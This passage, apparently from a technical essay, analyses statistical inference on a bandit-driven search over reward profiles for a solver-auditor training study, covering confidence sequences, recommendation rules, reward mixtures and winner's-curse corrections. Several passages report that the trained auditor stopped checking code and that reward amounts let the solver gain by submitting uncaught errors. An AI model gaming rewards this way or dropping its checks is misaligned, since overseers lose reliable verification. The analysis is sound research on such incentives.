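In the paper's simulations, with 25 pulls per batch, batched least squares kept its false-positive rate closer to 5% than Hadad and colleagues' adaptive weighting method did below about 300 total pulls. Beyond 500 pulls, both were accurate, and adaptive weighting detected slightly more real differences. When the scores drifted from batch to batch but the difference stayed the same, only batched least squares had a guarantee, and it could also be much more powerful.

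### Intervals that hold at every round

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each possible sample size, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true mean. It lets the analyst stop early and, as Bibaut and Kallus explain, also solves the problem of adaptive sampling. If a profile has a fixed mean, its successive scores are independent draws from one distribution, whatever rule the controller follows. The rule affects only the number of draws, which is random. Because the intervals hold simultaneously for every number of draws, they hold for the number that occurred.

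The simplest construction divides the 5% error among all sample sizes, giving $0.05/(n(n+1))$ to size $n$. These shares add up to 5%. The interval after $n$ uses is then the average plus or minus

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2\ln\bigl(2n(n+1)/0.05\bigr)}{n}}.$$

After ten uses, the half-width is $4.1\,s/\sqrt{10}$, which makes the interval about twice as wide as the ordinary one. More refined constructions give narrower intervals. For a 95% interval on the difference between two profiles, the analyst has to build each profile's confidence sequence at 97.5%, because the two error rates add up.

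Confidence sequences need no selection probabilities and work with UCB, but they require a known limit $s$ on the noise. If the analyst knows only that scores lie between −1 and 1, then $s=1$ and the interval after ten uses is ±1.3, which is too wide to be useful. Averaging each score over 200 independent problems limits the noise from testing to 0.07, but randomness in training adds an unknown amount. In simulations by Hadad and colleagues, confidence sequences were conservative and often wide. Zhang, Janson and Murphy found that a related bound had very little power compared with methods based on the normal approximation. The extra width is worthwhile mainly for a search that may stop early.

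### What each method needs

| Method | Selection probabilities | What must stay constant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean, ordinary interval | Not needed | Each profile's mean | Needs a stable controller and a long search |
| Plain mean, Han's percentiles | Not needed | Each profile's mean | Only for standard Thompson sampling; analyst must know about ties |
| IPW | Logged, always above zero | Nothing, for unbiasedness | Large errors, not always normal |
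| AIPW | Logged, always above zero | Nothing, for unbiasedness | Not always normal |
| Adaptively weighted AIPW | Logged, shrinking slowly at most | Each profile's mean | Slight bias in short searches |
| Weighted M-estimators | Logged, above a minimum | The whole distribution of scores | The model must be right |
| Batched least squares | Fixed within each batch | The difference between profiles | Needs many uses per batch |
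| Confidence sequence | Not needed | Each profile's mean | Wide; needs a known limit on the noise |

### A log with 80 rounds and changing means

Now take a log like Princeton's, with eight profiles, about ten uses of each, and expected scores that change through both drift and carry-over.

Drift alone removes the guarantees of every method that requires a fixed mean. In the earlier drift example, the averages of two identical profiles differed by 0.07 because the controller favored one of them late in the search. A confidence sequence would be centered on the same misleading averages. Square-root weights reduce the gap but do not remove it, because each profile has its own weights and the favored one puts more weight on late rounds. In that example, the adaptively weighted estimates would average 0.161 and 0.121, a gap of 0.04. IPW and AIPW with equal weights would average 0.15 for both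 profiles. Batched least squares also gives an expected difference of zero, as long as the picks within each batch are random.

Carry-over also breaks the guarantee of batched least squares, because its proof assumes that a score does not depend on earlier picks. IPW and AIPW remain unbiased, but they estimate a profile's average one-round performance along the path of this particular search rather than its fixed-run value. Given the history, the expected value of $\Gamma_t(a)$ is the expected score of profile $a$ if the controller picked it in round $t$, starting from the model the search had reached by then. Differences between profiles in this average can be far from differences in fixed-run value, as in the earlier carry-over example (0.05 against 0.50). None of the methods in the table gives an interval for the fixed-run value from a log with carry-over.

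For a one-round difference, the best option is AIPW with equal weights and one prediction $m_t$ for all profiles. The estimate then simplifies to

$$\hat\Delta=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\frac{\mathbf 1\{a_t=A\}}{p_t(A)}-\frac{\mathbf 1\{a_t=B\}}{p_t(B)}\right)(y_t-m_t).$$

The average of the last few scores, whichever profiles produced them, is a good prediction here because it follows the drift, whereas the average of a profile's own past scores would lag behind. In the Princeton log, the analyst would have to leave out the first eight rounds because their fixed order gave each profile a probability of 0 or 1 of being chosen.

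The interval still depends on a normal approximation, which is rough with ten uses per profile. The approximation should be less of a problem if the probabilities stayed within the range implied by the final estimates, 9% to 18%, because no score would then have a weight above about 11.

Limited precision is the bigger problem. Suppose each profile has a one-in-eight chance of being chosen in every round and scores typically differ from their predictions by 0.06. The standard error of the difference between two profiles is then $0.06\sqrt{(8+8)/80}\approx0.027$, and the 95% interval is about ±0.05, three times the gap between the highest and lowest of Princeton's eight final estimates. Narrowing the interval to ±0.017, the size of that gap, would take nearly ten times as many rounds.

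## Choosing between the winner, the most-used profile and a mixture

After a search, a team that plans to train new models can adopt the profile with the highest average score, adopt the one the controller used most, or combine several. If one profile is clearly better and its mean score stays constant, it will usually have both the highest average and the most uses after a long search. Near-ties and carry-over make the choice harder, and the Princeton search had both.

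### Three recommendation rules

In *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008) separate the final recommendation from the sampling before it. They evaluate the recommendation by its simple regret, the gap $\mu^*-\mu_J$ between the mean of the best arm and the mean of the recommended arm $J$. For example, a company might test several formulas for a cosmetic cream and then sell one of them. It hardly matters if some of the tested formulas are poor, so regret during testing is the wrong measure.

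The table compares three rules for picking the profile $J$. Its last column gives each rule's guarantee when a UCB algorithm did the sampling with a bonus of $\sqrt{\alpha\log t/n_a}$ and $\alpha > 1$.

| Rule | Recommendation | Expected simple regret after $T$ rounds of UCB |
|---|---|---|
| Best average | The arm with the highest average score | At most of order $1/T^{c}$, where $c$ depends on the gaps between arms |
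| Most used | The arm with the most pulls | At most of order $1/T^{2(\alpha-1)}$, once $T$ is large enough |
| Random draw | Arm $a$ with probability $n_a/T$ | At most of order $\alpha\log T/T$ |

If the search uses all $K$ arms equally, the number of uses carries no information, and best average is the only sensible rule of the three. Its expected simple regret is then at most

$$\sum_a \Delta_a\,e^{-\Delta_a^2\,T/K},$$

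where $\Delta_a$ is the gap between arm $a$ and the best arm and $T$ is a multiple of $K$. This shrinks exponentially with the length of the search, much faster than anything in the table.

Equal sampling does better in the long run because it gives the best arm $T/K$ pulls even if that arm starts with a run of low scores. After such a start, UCB gives the arm only about $\log T$ pulls, as it would a poor arm, and these may be too few to correct the low estimate. Bubeck and colleagues prove a general version of this: the lower the regret an algorithm guarantees during the search, the higher its simple regret can be at the end. A later survey, *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), describes the two goals as fundamentally different and says they call for different algorithms.

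The theorem describes very long searches. In simulations with 20 arms, Bubeck and colleagues found that UCB sampling led to better picks than equal sampling in searches of moderate length, because it quickly concentrated on the strongest arms. The results for short searches were unclear. Picking the arm with the best average usually beat picking the most-used arm, even though its guarantee under UCB is weaker, and they suspect that this guarantee is too pessimistic.

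At the length of the Princeton search, the guarantees are nearly uninformative. For eight arms, 80 rounds and scores between 0 and 1, equal sampling with the best-average rule guarantees an expected simple regret of at most 0.87, whatever the arms' distributions. The corresponding bound for UCB with the most-used rule is above 1, the largest regret possible with these scores. The table's faster rate for the most-used rule applies only after a waiting period, which is about 72,000 rounds when $\alpha=2$ and the gap between the best two arms is 0.1. None of these results covers Thompson sampling.

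### Why the random draw loses the average regret

The random draw is the easiest rule to analyze. It picks arm $a$ with probability $n_a/T$ and then loses $\mu^*-\mu_a$ compared with the best arm. Averaging over the draw and over repetitions of the search gives

$$E[\mu^*-\mu_J]=E\left[\sum_a\frac{n_a}{T}\,(\mu^*-\mu_a)\right]=\frac{E[\text{Regret}(T)]}{T}.$$

Suppose profile A has a mean of 0.30 and profile B a mean of 0.20, and the controller used A in 56 rounds and B in 24. The regret over the search is $24\times0.10=2.4$, or 0.03 per round. Drawing a profile at random in proportion to its use picks B with probability $24/80=0.3$. Picking B loses 0.10, so the average loss is also 0.03. Any algorithm with low regret therefore provides a decent recommendation rule without further rounds.

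The equality holds only if each profile has the same mean after the search as during it, and carry-over violates this condition. In the earlier carry-over example, the search used profile B in 10% of rounds, and B's average was 0.05 below A's, so the loss from a random draw, estimated from the log, is $0.1\times0.05=0.005$. Fresh models trained under A and B alone score 0.30 and −0.20. A team that drew a profile and trained a new model with it would therefore lose $0.1\times0.50=0.05$ on average, ten times the estimate from the log.

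### The rules applied to the Princeton log

Agarwal and colleagues publish the controller's final state. The last column below, calculated from their figures with $\sigma=0.55$, is the standard deviation of the noise the controller would have added to each average in an 81st round.

| Profile | Uses | Discounted count | Final average | Noise in next draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient solver catch | 11 | 0.69 | 0.2777 | 0.42 |
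| Silent-failure penalty | 10 | 1.78 | 0.2715 | 0.33 |
| Default | 9 | 0.44 | 0.2715 | 0.46 |
| High abstain | 11 | 1.33 | 0.2701 | 0.36 |
| False-positive averse | 11 | 2.05 | 0.2669 | 0.32 |
| Audit seeking | 10 | 1.57 | 0.2662 | 0.34 |
| Strict solver catch | 10 | 1.88 | 0.2628 | 0.32 |
| Medium abstain | 8 | 0.26 | 0.2603 | 0.49 |

The averages span 0.0174, and the noise is 18 to 28 times as large. With the paper's other value of $\sigma$, 0.65, the noise would range from 0.37 to 0.58. Under either value, the top profile's draw would exceed the bottom profile's only 51% of the time. By the end of the search, the scores barely influenced which profile the controller picked.

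However, the controller spread its choices across the profiles more evenly than chance would usually produce. Choosing uniformly at random in the 72 rounds after its opening pass would have given counts this even less than 1% of the time. The likely reason for the evenness is discounting, which brings the controller back to profiles it has not used for a while and so made the search behave a little like a rotation.

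The recommendation rules give different results on this log. Lenient solver catch has the best average. It ties with high abstain and false-positive averse for most used, and one more round could have put any of the three ahead. False-positive averse ranks first by discounted count, which gives more weight to recent use. A random draw would pick each profile with a probability between 10% and 14%, which is little different from ignoring the log.

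More rounds would help only if there were very many of them. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* describes a method for finding the best arm that works in phases and drops the arm with the lowest average after each phase. The number of rounds it needs grows roughly in proportion to

$$H=\sum_{a\neq a^*}\frac{1}{\Delta_a^2}.$$

If seven profiles each have a mean score 0.1 below the best profile's, $H$ is 700. If Princeton's final averages were the true means, $H$ would be about 93,000. Less noisy scores reduce the number of rounds needed, but the Princeton case would still be more than a hundred times harder than the first.

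Apart from the statistics, the winner's reward values are a reason to distrust it. Lenient solver catch gives the solver 0.35 for an uncaught error and only 0.10 for abstaining, although the designer values an uncaught error at −1.0. Its auditor rewards are identical to the default's, and the auditor in the fixed-default run stopped checking. If the auditor also stopped checking in a fresh run under lenient solver catch, then on every problem the solver would get more reward by guessing than by abstaining. High abstain also has the default's auditor rewards, and false-positive averse doubles the auditor's reward for abstaining on correct code. None of the three most-used profiles penalizes the auditor for abstaining on wrong code. Each may have looked good in the search only because other profiles kept the auditor checking.

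### Four kinds of mixture

If no single profile stands out in the log, an alternative is to combine several. The table covers the three kinds of mixture mentioned earlier and a fourth, randomizing among finished models. Here $w_a$ is the weight of profile $a$, such as its share of the uses in the search.

| What the team does | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Draws one profile for each training run and keeps it | $\sum_a w_a F(a)$ |
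| Draws a new profile every round | $E[Y_T(A_1,\dots,A_T)]$ |
| Averages the reward amounts into one list and trains on that | $F(\bar a)$, where $\bar a=\sum_a w_a\,a$ |
| Trains several models and picks one at random for each task | $\sum_m w_m\,q(M_m)$ |

If training responds linearly to the rewards, the first three designs have the same expected score. In the carry-over example, profile A adds 0.03 per round and B subtracts 0.02. With weights of 90% and 10% and a linear response, the averaged list adds $0.9\times0.03-0.1\times0.02=0.025$ per round, so the model settles at 0.25. Switching every round also averages 0.25 in the long run, and so does drawing one profile per run, since $0.9\times0.30-0.1\times0.20=0.25$.

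Even then, the designs carry different risks. Drawing one profile per run produces a model that scores −0.20 one time in ten, whereas switching every round produces models that score around 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.03.

Randomizing among finished models lets the team test every model first and discard the bad ones, but it requires training and storing several models. The Princeton study contains a rough trial of this design. It tested all 64 pairings of saved solvers and auditors, and the average over those pairings is what a team would get by drawing a solver and an auditor independently for each task.

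| Models used | Principal value |
|---|---|
| Solver and auditor drawn from all eight checkpoints | 0.165 |
| A matched pair drawn from all eight checkpoints | 0.173 |
| Solver and auditor drawn from the last four checkpoints | 0.238 |
| The final solver with the final auditor | 0.213 |
| The best of the 64 pairs | 0.286 |

Randomizing over the whole run does worse than using the final pair because it includes solvers that had barely trained. Randomizing over the later half does about as well as the final pair, and the difference of 0.025 is small enough to be noise. The best pair combines the final solver with an auditor saved after about a quarter of the run, but its score is the highest of 64 noisy results. These checkpoints come from different stages of one run, so the grid does not measure how a mixture of models trained under different profiles would perform.

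### The average profile

The published tables are enough to calculate the averaged reward list for the Princeton search. The table below gives the nine amounts that differ from the default, with penalties as negative numbers. The middle column weights each profile by its number of uses, and the last column weights all eight equally.

| Outcome | Default | Weighted by uses | Weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
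| Solver abstains | 0.10 | 0.172 | 0.169 |
| Solver's error is caught | −1.00 | −1.018 | −1.025 |
| Solver's error goes uncaught | 0.10 | 0.016 | 0.013 |
| Auditor catches a bug | 1.00 | 1.053 | 1.056 |
| Auditor raises a false alarm | −1.00 | −1.040 | −1.031 |
| Auditor abstains on correct code | 0.05 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| Auditor abstains on wrong code | 0.00 | −0.069 | −0.069 |
| Auditor's test misses a bug | −0.15 | −0.329 | −0.331 |
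| Auditor's test is invalid | −2.00 | −1.638 | −1.650 |

When the auditor catches nothing, the default gives the solver no reason to abstain. The averaged list fixes this weakness by making abstention the better choice on any problem the solver has less than a 16% chance of getting right. When the auditor catches every error, the threshold is 59%, close to the default's 55%.

The averaged list changes the auditor's incentives less than it seems to. The penalty for missing a bug more than doubles, but it applies only if the auditor wrote a test, while abstaining on wrong code loses 0.069. The larger penalty therefore discourages a weak auditor from writing tests. In the earlier example, valid tests had to catch at least 38% of the bugs for testing to earn a higher reward than abstaining under the default, compared with 37% under the averaged list. If weak incentives made the auditor stop checking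 in the fixed-default run, the averaged list would probably have the same problem.

### Averaging the rewards or switching between them

Averaging hides the differences between profiles that may make switching useful. With the same assumptions, the catch rate that makes testing worthwhile is 25% under audit seeking, 39% under false-positive averse and 46% under the silent-failure penalty. The remaining profiles have the default's auditor rewards and its requirement of 38%. (The silent-failure penalty has the highest requirement because a missed bug costs the auditor 1.25, so it may be a weaker candidate for a fixed run than its name suggests.)

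If an auditor catches 30% of bugs, the averaged list rewards it for abstaining in every round, while a search that switches profiles rewards it for writing tests in the ten rounds of audit seeking. If those rounds raise its catch rate to 40%, most of the other profiles then reward testing as well. A short period under an unusual profile can therefore have a lasting effect that the average of all the profiles would never produce. A few rounds under a bad profile could also stop the auditor from checking altogether.

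GRPO adds another difference between the two designs. Its standard version subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s_r}.$$

Agarwal and colleagues report that they normalize within groups of eight answers but do not give the formula. If their software divides by the standard deviation, the size of a reward gap often stops mattering, because normalization removes it in any group with only two different rewards. For example, in a group with two abstentions and six uncaught errors, the rewards are 0.55 and 0.10 under high abstain, and 0.172 and 0.016 under the averaged list. In both cases the abstentions get a normalized value of +1.73 and the errors get −0.58.

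In groups of that kind, the search pushed the solver in different directions from round to round. Counting by profile, abstaining received a higher reward than an uncaught error in 39 of the 80 rounds and a lower one in 11. In the other 30 the rewards were equal, so the solver learned nothing from the comparison. Under the averaged list, abstaining would receive the higher reward in all 80 rounds, and the net push toward abstaining would be nearly three times as strong for the same groups of answers. Without the division, the total push over 80 rounds would be the same under the two designs.

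The auditor's groups show a similar pattern. When the code is correct and no test raises a false alarm, abstaining earns a higher reward than writing a harmless test in 60 of the 80 rounds and an equal reward in the other 20. Under the averaged list, abstaining would earn more in every round. The difference is only 0.044, but after normalization it would have as much effect as a large one.

One of Princeton's side experiments suggests that small rewards for abstaining can have large effects. Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver alone, with a reward of 1 for correct code, 0.1 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Attempting a problem had the higher expected reward whenever the chance of success was above 10%, but the final solver abstained on 97.5% of its validation answers and on all 400 LiveCodeBench problems. Normalization would explain this, because it makes a gap of 0.1 count as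 much as a gap of 1 in a group without a correct answer. The training also had no penalty for moving away from the original model.

A fixed run under the averaged list might therefore fail differently from the fixed-default run. If the auditor stopped checking, the solver would probably drift toward abstaining instead of guessing. A solver that always abstains scores 0.1, which is far better than the default's −0.7475 on LiveCodeBench but worse than the adaptive run's final score of 0.213 on validation problems. This prediction is based on the reward amounts, and only a training run can test it.

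### When play cycles

In a game between two learners, average behavior over time can settle while current behavior keeps changing, as happens in the Princeton paper's theoretical model. The solver gives a correct answer with probability $p$, and the auditor checks it with probability $q$. Because the solver benefits from cutting corners, it does better by being correct only if the auditor checks often enough, and the auditor does better by checking only if errors are common enough.

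Suppose the solver earns 1 unless an audit exposes an error, in which case it loses 1, and cutting corners is worth an extra 1. Correct answers then pay more when $q$ is above 0.5. Suppose the auditor earns 1 for catching an error, loses 0.5 for flagging a correct answer and pays 0.1 for each audit. Auditing then pays when $p$ is below 0.6. If each side adjusts its probability continuously in proportion to what it stands to gain,

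$$\frac{dp}{dt}=2q-1,\qquad \frac{dq}{dt}=0.9-1.5\,p.$$

The two probabilities circle the point $p=0.6$, $q=0.5$ without ever reaching it. If they start at $p=0.8$ and $q=0.5$, the solver's accuracy swings between 40% and 80% and the auditing rate between 33% and 67%. Their averages over a full cycle are exactly 60% and 50%. The share of answers that are wrong and unaudited averages 20% but ranges from 9% to 34% over the cycle.

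If a team keeps the last pair of models from such a run, the result depends on when in the cycle the training stopped. Picking at random among pairs saved over a full cycle gives the average of 20%. Training on an averaged reward list does not help, because changing the reward amounts moves the center of the cycle but does not stop the cycling.

Agarwal and colleagues evaluate the models throughout training instead of relying on the equilibrium because learning in games can cycle. They also argue that changing the rewards over time could hold the models near a desirable point that no fixed rewards would make stable. Their saved checkpoints show no obvious cycle, although eight checkpoints could easily miss a short one. The matched pairs improve from −0.053 at the start to 0.240 around the middle of the run, then stay between 0.213 and 0.268.

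### The dispute over the fixed baseline

The averaged list came up in an online discussion of the paper in May 2026. One of the paper's authors had said that the fixed baselines included the bandit's most popular reward profile. A commenter asked why that profile should make a good baseline, given that it had done well only in an environment the other profiles helped create. Since the controller draws from many profiles, the commenter suggested comparing the default with their weighted average, first on paper and ideally in a training run. The author called this a good suggestion and offered to add it to the experiments, but did not expect it to change the results. The author argued that even if the average performed well, nobody could have found it without running the bandit, so its success would still support the method.

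The commenter was right to doubt the baseline, since six of the other seven profiles were used more often than the default. Even a clear lead in use would have been weak evidence about how the default would perform in a fixed run, because of carry-over. Its third place by average score is weak evidence for the same reason.

The author's reply would be reasonable if the search had strongly favored some profiles. The weights would contain information that only the search could supply, and a good result for the average would show that the bandit is useful for tuning a fixed list. That result would still weaken the paper's separate claim that rewards need to change during training.

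The reply fails for this search because the controller used the profiles so evenly that the list weighted by uses is almost the same as the plain average of the eight candidates. No amount differs by more than 0.013. Anyone could have calculated the plain average before the first round. If it matched the adaptive run, the credit would go to whoever wrote the eight profiles, because the bandit's scores had almost no effect on the weights.

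Version 5 of the paper, from November 2026, contains no run under an averaged list. Even if the average performed poorly, that would not show that the bandit's use of scores helps, because switching profiles at random might work just as well. Separating the two requires new control runs. The commenter also proposed taking a point in training where the solver performs well, fixing the rewards there and continuing to train. If performance then fell while a run that kept switching held steady, the benefit would come from the switching itself, and no single profile in the log would be the right one to carry forward.

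## Correcting an estimate for having been picked

The top profile's average is usually higher than the score a team should expect if it carries that profile forward, as in the two-arm example. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

Suppose eight profiles are equally good, and a team measures each independently with normally distributed errors and a standard error of 0.05. The highest of eight standard normal draws averages 1.42, so the winning estimate overshoots by $1.42\times0.05\approx0.07$ on average. The winner's ordinary 95% interval misses the true value when the largest error exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Each error stays below that limit with probability 0.975, so all eight do with probability $0.975^8\approx0.82$. The interval therefore covers the winner's true value about 82% of the time, and when it misses, it almost always lies entirely above the true value.

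### Valid for this winner, or valid on average

The size of the overshoot depends on which profile won. Xu, Qian and Gao (2025), in *MUSE*, derive it exactly for a choice between two options. If both have standard error $s$ and the winner's true mean is higher than the loser's by $d$, the winner's estimate overshoots on average by

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\varphi\bigl(d/(s\sqrt2)\bigr)}{\Phi\bigl(d/(s\sqrt2)\bigr)},$$

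where $d$ is negative if the worse option won. Take two profiles with true values of 0.30 and 0.20 and a standard error of 0.05.

| Which profile wins | How often | Average overshoot | Coverage of the ordinary 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better one | 92% | 0.006 | 96% |
| The worse one | 8% | 0.066 | 80% |

Averaged over both rows, the coverage is exactly 95%. With two equally precise estimates, this holds whatever the true gap, so checking average coverage would not reveal that the interval is unreliable whenever the worse profile wins.

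An interval with marginal validity covers the winner's true value in 95% of repetitions, averaged over whichever profiles win. Conditional validity is stricter because it requires 95% coverage among the repetitions in which this profile won. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* that the right choice depends on the question. Someone assessing drug A because it won a trial needs conditional validity, but marginal validity may be enough for someone asking whether the winning treatment's efficacy has changed, whichever treatment that is.

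By that reasoning, a reviewer should ask for conditional validity when a paper reports the value of a specific profile. Marginal validity is enough for a team that runs many searches and wants its forecasts to be right overall. If the conditional interval is too wide to use, the log cannot support a precise claim about that profile, and the reviewer should ask for new data.

### Seven intervals for the same winner

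Suppose a team estimates the values of eight profiles as 0.34, 0.33, 0.30, 0.28, 0.26, 0.25, 0.22 and 0.18, with independent errors and a standard error of 0.05. These estimates could easily arise even if all eight profiles had a true value of 0.27. The table gives 95% intervals for the top profile, first with these estimates and then with the other seven lowered by 0.20, so that the top profile is clearly ahead.

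| Method | Runner-up at 0.33 | Runner-up at 0.13 | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interval | 0.24 to 0.44 | 0.24 to 0.44 | Neither |
| Simultaneous | 0.20 to 0.48 | 0.20 to 0.48 | Marginal |
| Zoom correction | 0.20 to 0.48 | 0.20 to 0.47 | Marginal |
| Conditional | −0.58 to 0.41 | 0.24 to 0.44 | Conditional |
| Hybrid | 0.17 to 0.42 | 0.24 to 0.44 | Marginal |
| Sample splitting | 0.14 to 0.42 | 0.14 to 0.42 | Conditional |
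| Randomized selection | 0.08 to 0.41 | 0.24 to 0.44 | Conditional |

**Simultaneous intervals** cover all eight true values at once in 95% of repetitions, so they also cover the winner's, however the team chose it. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% error rate by eight. This raises the multiplier on the standard error from 1.96 to 2.73 and widens the interval from ±0.098 to ±0.137. The correction works even if the eight errors depend on one another, but it widens the interval by the same amount whether the winner led narrowly or by a wide margin.

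**The zoom correction** makes a smaller adjustment when some candidates are clearly worse than the winner. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, test each possible true value $t$ for the winner. They set the winner's error limit to $r$ and the limit for each competitor with estimate $x_j$ to the larger of $r$ and $(t-x_j)/3$. They then choose the smallest $r$ that keeps the chance of any error exceeding its limit at 5%, and keep $t$ if it lies within $r$ of the winning estimate. A competitor far below $t$ has a large limit, so it contributes little to that 5% chance.

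This changes nothing for the eight numbers. At the upper end of the interval, even the weakest profile's value of $(0.476-0.18)/3\approx0.10$ is smaller than $r$, which is 0.136. With eight candidates, a competitor affects the upper end only if it is at least about 5.5 standard errors below the winner, and the lower end only if it is at least about 11 below. The method is therefore most useful with a long list of candidates, many of them poor. Like Bonferroni, it can allow for any dependence between the errors.

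**Conditional intervals** account for the winner having had to beat the runner-up's estimate of 0.33. Given that it did, its estimate follows a normal distribution truncated below at 0.33. The 95% interval contains every true mean for which the winner's estimate of 0.34 would not be an extreme draw from that distribution. If the true mean were far below 0.33, most draws above 0.33 would be only slightly above it, as 0.34 is, so the data cannot rule out very low means. The interval extends down to −0.58, and the median-unbiased estimate, which is equally likely to be too high or too low, is 0.175.

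The problem arises because the runner-up's score is so close to the winner's. The lower end of the interval would be 0.14 if the runner-up had scored 0.29, and 0.22 if it had scored 0.24. Zrnic and Fithian cite a proof by Danijel Kivaranovic and Hannes Leeb that the expected length of these intervals is infinite.

Sood (2024), in *Selective inference is easier with p-values*, gives a simpler way to see this. Suppose the team wants to show that the winner's true value is above 0.20. The one-sided p-values for the two leading profiles are 0.0026 and 0.0047. The simultaneous test at the 5% level supports the claim, because the smallest p-value is below the required 0.0064. The conditional test does not, because it requires the ratio of the two smallest p-values to be below 0.05, and the ratio is 0.55. Given that the winner beat the runner-up, its p-value must lie between 0 and 0.0047, and 0.0026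 is unremarkable within that range.

**The hybrid method**, by Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey, limits how far the conditional interval can extend. It first builds simultaneous intervals at a much higher confidence level, usually 99.5%, which gives 0.34 ± 0.17 for the winner. It then assumes the true value lies inside that range and computes a conditional interval with the remaining error allowance. When the runner-up is close, the lower end of the result is almost exactly 0.17, the bottom of the range. When the winner is clear, the result is nearly the ordinary interval. Sood shows that the hybrid always improves on splitting the 5% error allowance between a simultaneous and a conditional interval and using the tighter limit, though probably not by much.

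**Sample splitting** uses half the data to pick the winner and the other half to estimate its value. Suppose the profile with the highest first-half average scored 0.40 in that half and 0.28 in the second. The team reports only the second-half estimate, 0.28 ± 0.14, which is unbiased because luck in the first half doesn't affect the second. But choosing with half the data makes mistakes more likely. For two profiles whose true values differ by 0.05, the chance of picking the worse one rises from 24% to 31%.

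**Randomized selection** uses all the data for both steps but adds a little chance to the pick. Bakshi and colleagues choose profile $a$, with estimate $x_a$, with probability

$$P(a)=\frac{\exp\bigl(x_a/(\tau\sigma_x)\bigr)}{\sum_b\exp\bigl(x_b/(\tau\sigma_x)\bigr)},$$

where $\sigma_x$ is the standard deviation of the eight estimates. The team sets a budget $q$ for the average loss in estimated score, measured in units of $\sigma_x$, and uses $\tau=q/\ln 8$. With $q=0.5$, the profile at 0.34 has a 67% chance of being picked and the one at 0.33 has a 30% chance. The expected loss is 0.004, well within the budget of 0.025.

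The winner's chance of selection now rises gradually as its estimate increases, instead of jumping from 0 to 1 at the runner-up's score. A narrow lead is therefore weaker evidence that the true value is low, and the interval is about a third as long as the ordinary conditional one. In a simulation by Bakshi and colleagues, the ordinary conditional intervals were almost six times as long as the randomized ones. The randomized intervals were also shorter than the zoom intervals. In the table's close race, the zoom interval is shorter than the randomized one, but it isn't conditionally valid. The team has to make its actual decision by a single random draw, so anyone who has already picked the top estimate outright cannot use this method.

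### When a correction is worth its cost

A correction to the estimate does not improve the choice. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate three quantities that the term "winner's curse" tends to blur:

- the winner's estimate minus the winner's true value
- the winner's estimate minus the true value of the best option
- the simple regret, or the winner's true shortfall from the best option.

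Regret is the difference between the true average reward of the best option and that of the option the team picks. A team that only needs to choose an option should therefore pick the one with the highest average across all the data. Sample splitting increases regret because the team picks using only part of the data. Correcting the winner's estimate afterward leaves regret unchanged because the pick stays the same.

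The correction matters when a decision depends on the size of the estimate, such as whether the gain over the default profile justifies the expense of retraining. Even then it can do harm, because removing bias usually adds variance. Berman and colleagues warn that a corrected estimate may be so noisy that the team can no longer tell whether switching is worthwhile.

They compared the methods in simulated experiments with two options and 20 to 100 participants. No method was best for every purpose. Cross-fitting, which repeats sample splitting with the halves swapped and averages the two estimates, removed bias best when the options were tied. Sample splitting had the most reliable coverage. For moderate gaps, they recommend the hybrid interval for the winner's true value. For a true gap of 0.8 standard deviations of individual outcomes, they recommend the uncorrected estimate for every purpose.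 In their simulations, that gap equals 2.5 to 5.7 standard errors of one option's average, far more than the lead of 0.2 standard errors in the eight-profile example.

They also simulated experiments resembling those on a commercial A/B testing platform, where most differences are small or zero, and shrinkage had the lowest mean squared error. Shrinkage pulls every estimate toward the overall average, more strongly when noise could explain most of the spread. The eight estimates have a variance of 0.00294, of which noise accounts for 0.0025, leaving only 15% for real differences. The winner therefore keeps 15% of its lead over the average of 0.27, and its shrunken estimate is 0.28. As a forecast of the winner's score, 0.28 is much more plausible than the uncorrected 0.34 or the conditional estimate of 0.175. However, shrinkage offers no guarantee for a particular winner, and it would underrate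 a profile that really was exceptional.

### When the estimates come from a bandit

In a bandit search, the downward bias from adaptive sampling partly offsets the winner's curse, but the two aren't guaranteed to cancel. The conditional, hybrid and randomized intervals described earlier all assume roughly normal estimates with known variances and covariances, and a bandit's averages may not meet those assumptions.

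The simplest remedy for an existing log is to apply a Bonferroni correction to an interval that is valid under adaptive sampling. With eight profiles, the analyst uses a critical value of 2.73 instead of 1.96 in the weighted intervals described earlier. A confidence sequence widens less, and its half-width after ten uses rises from 4.1 to 4.6 times $s/\sqrt{10}$. Both corrected intervals are valid on average over winners if the original intervals were valid for each profile. Normal approximations are less accurate this far into the tails, which is a concern with ten scores per profile.

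*Optimal Conditional Inference in Adaptive Experiments* (Chen and Andrews, 2023) is the most relevant work on conditional validity. It covers experiments run in large batches, where earlier results may determine the sampling probabilities, the stopping time and the arm of interest. If the experimenter makes all these choices before the last batch, an ordinary confidence interval from the last batch alone is valid, conditional on every choice. The analyst does not need to know how the experimenter made them. Chen and Andrews prove that, without further assumptions, no method with this guarantee can do better.

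With most bandit algorithms, the analyst can get a slightly more precise estimate than the last batch alone gives, because the algorithms respond only to differences between arms. Adding 0.1 to every score would not change any picks made by Thompson sampling or by the discounted version in the Princeton study, so the overall level of the earlier scores has not influenced the design. If all arms are equally noisy, the analyst can recover this unused information from the sum of all scores before the last batch and combine it with the last batch.

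Chen and Andrews simulated three tied arms with four batches of 200 observations and built intervals for the arm that led after three batches.

| Method | Error rate (target 5%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Last batch only | 4.9% | 0.353 |
| Last batch plus the earlier total | 5.0% | 0.316 |
| Batch-by-batch method of Zhang, Janson and Murphy | 7.1% | 0.203 |
| Confidence sequence | 0.6% | 0.418 |

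The batch-by-batch method is accurate for an arm named in advance, but it does not correct for choosing the leader. (The confidence sequence had no such correction either, but it was wide enough to keep its error rate low anyway.)

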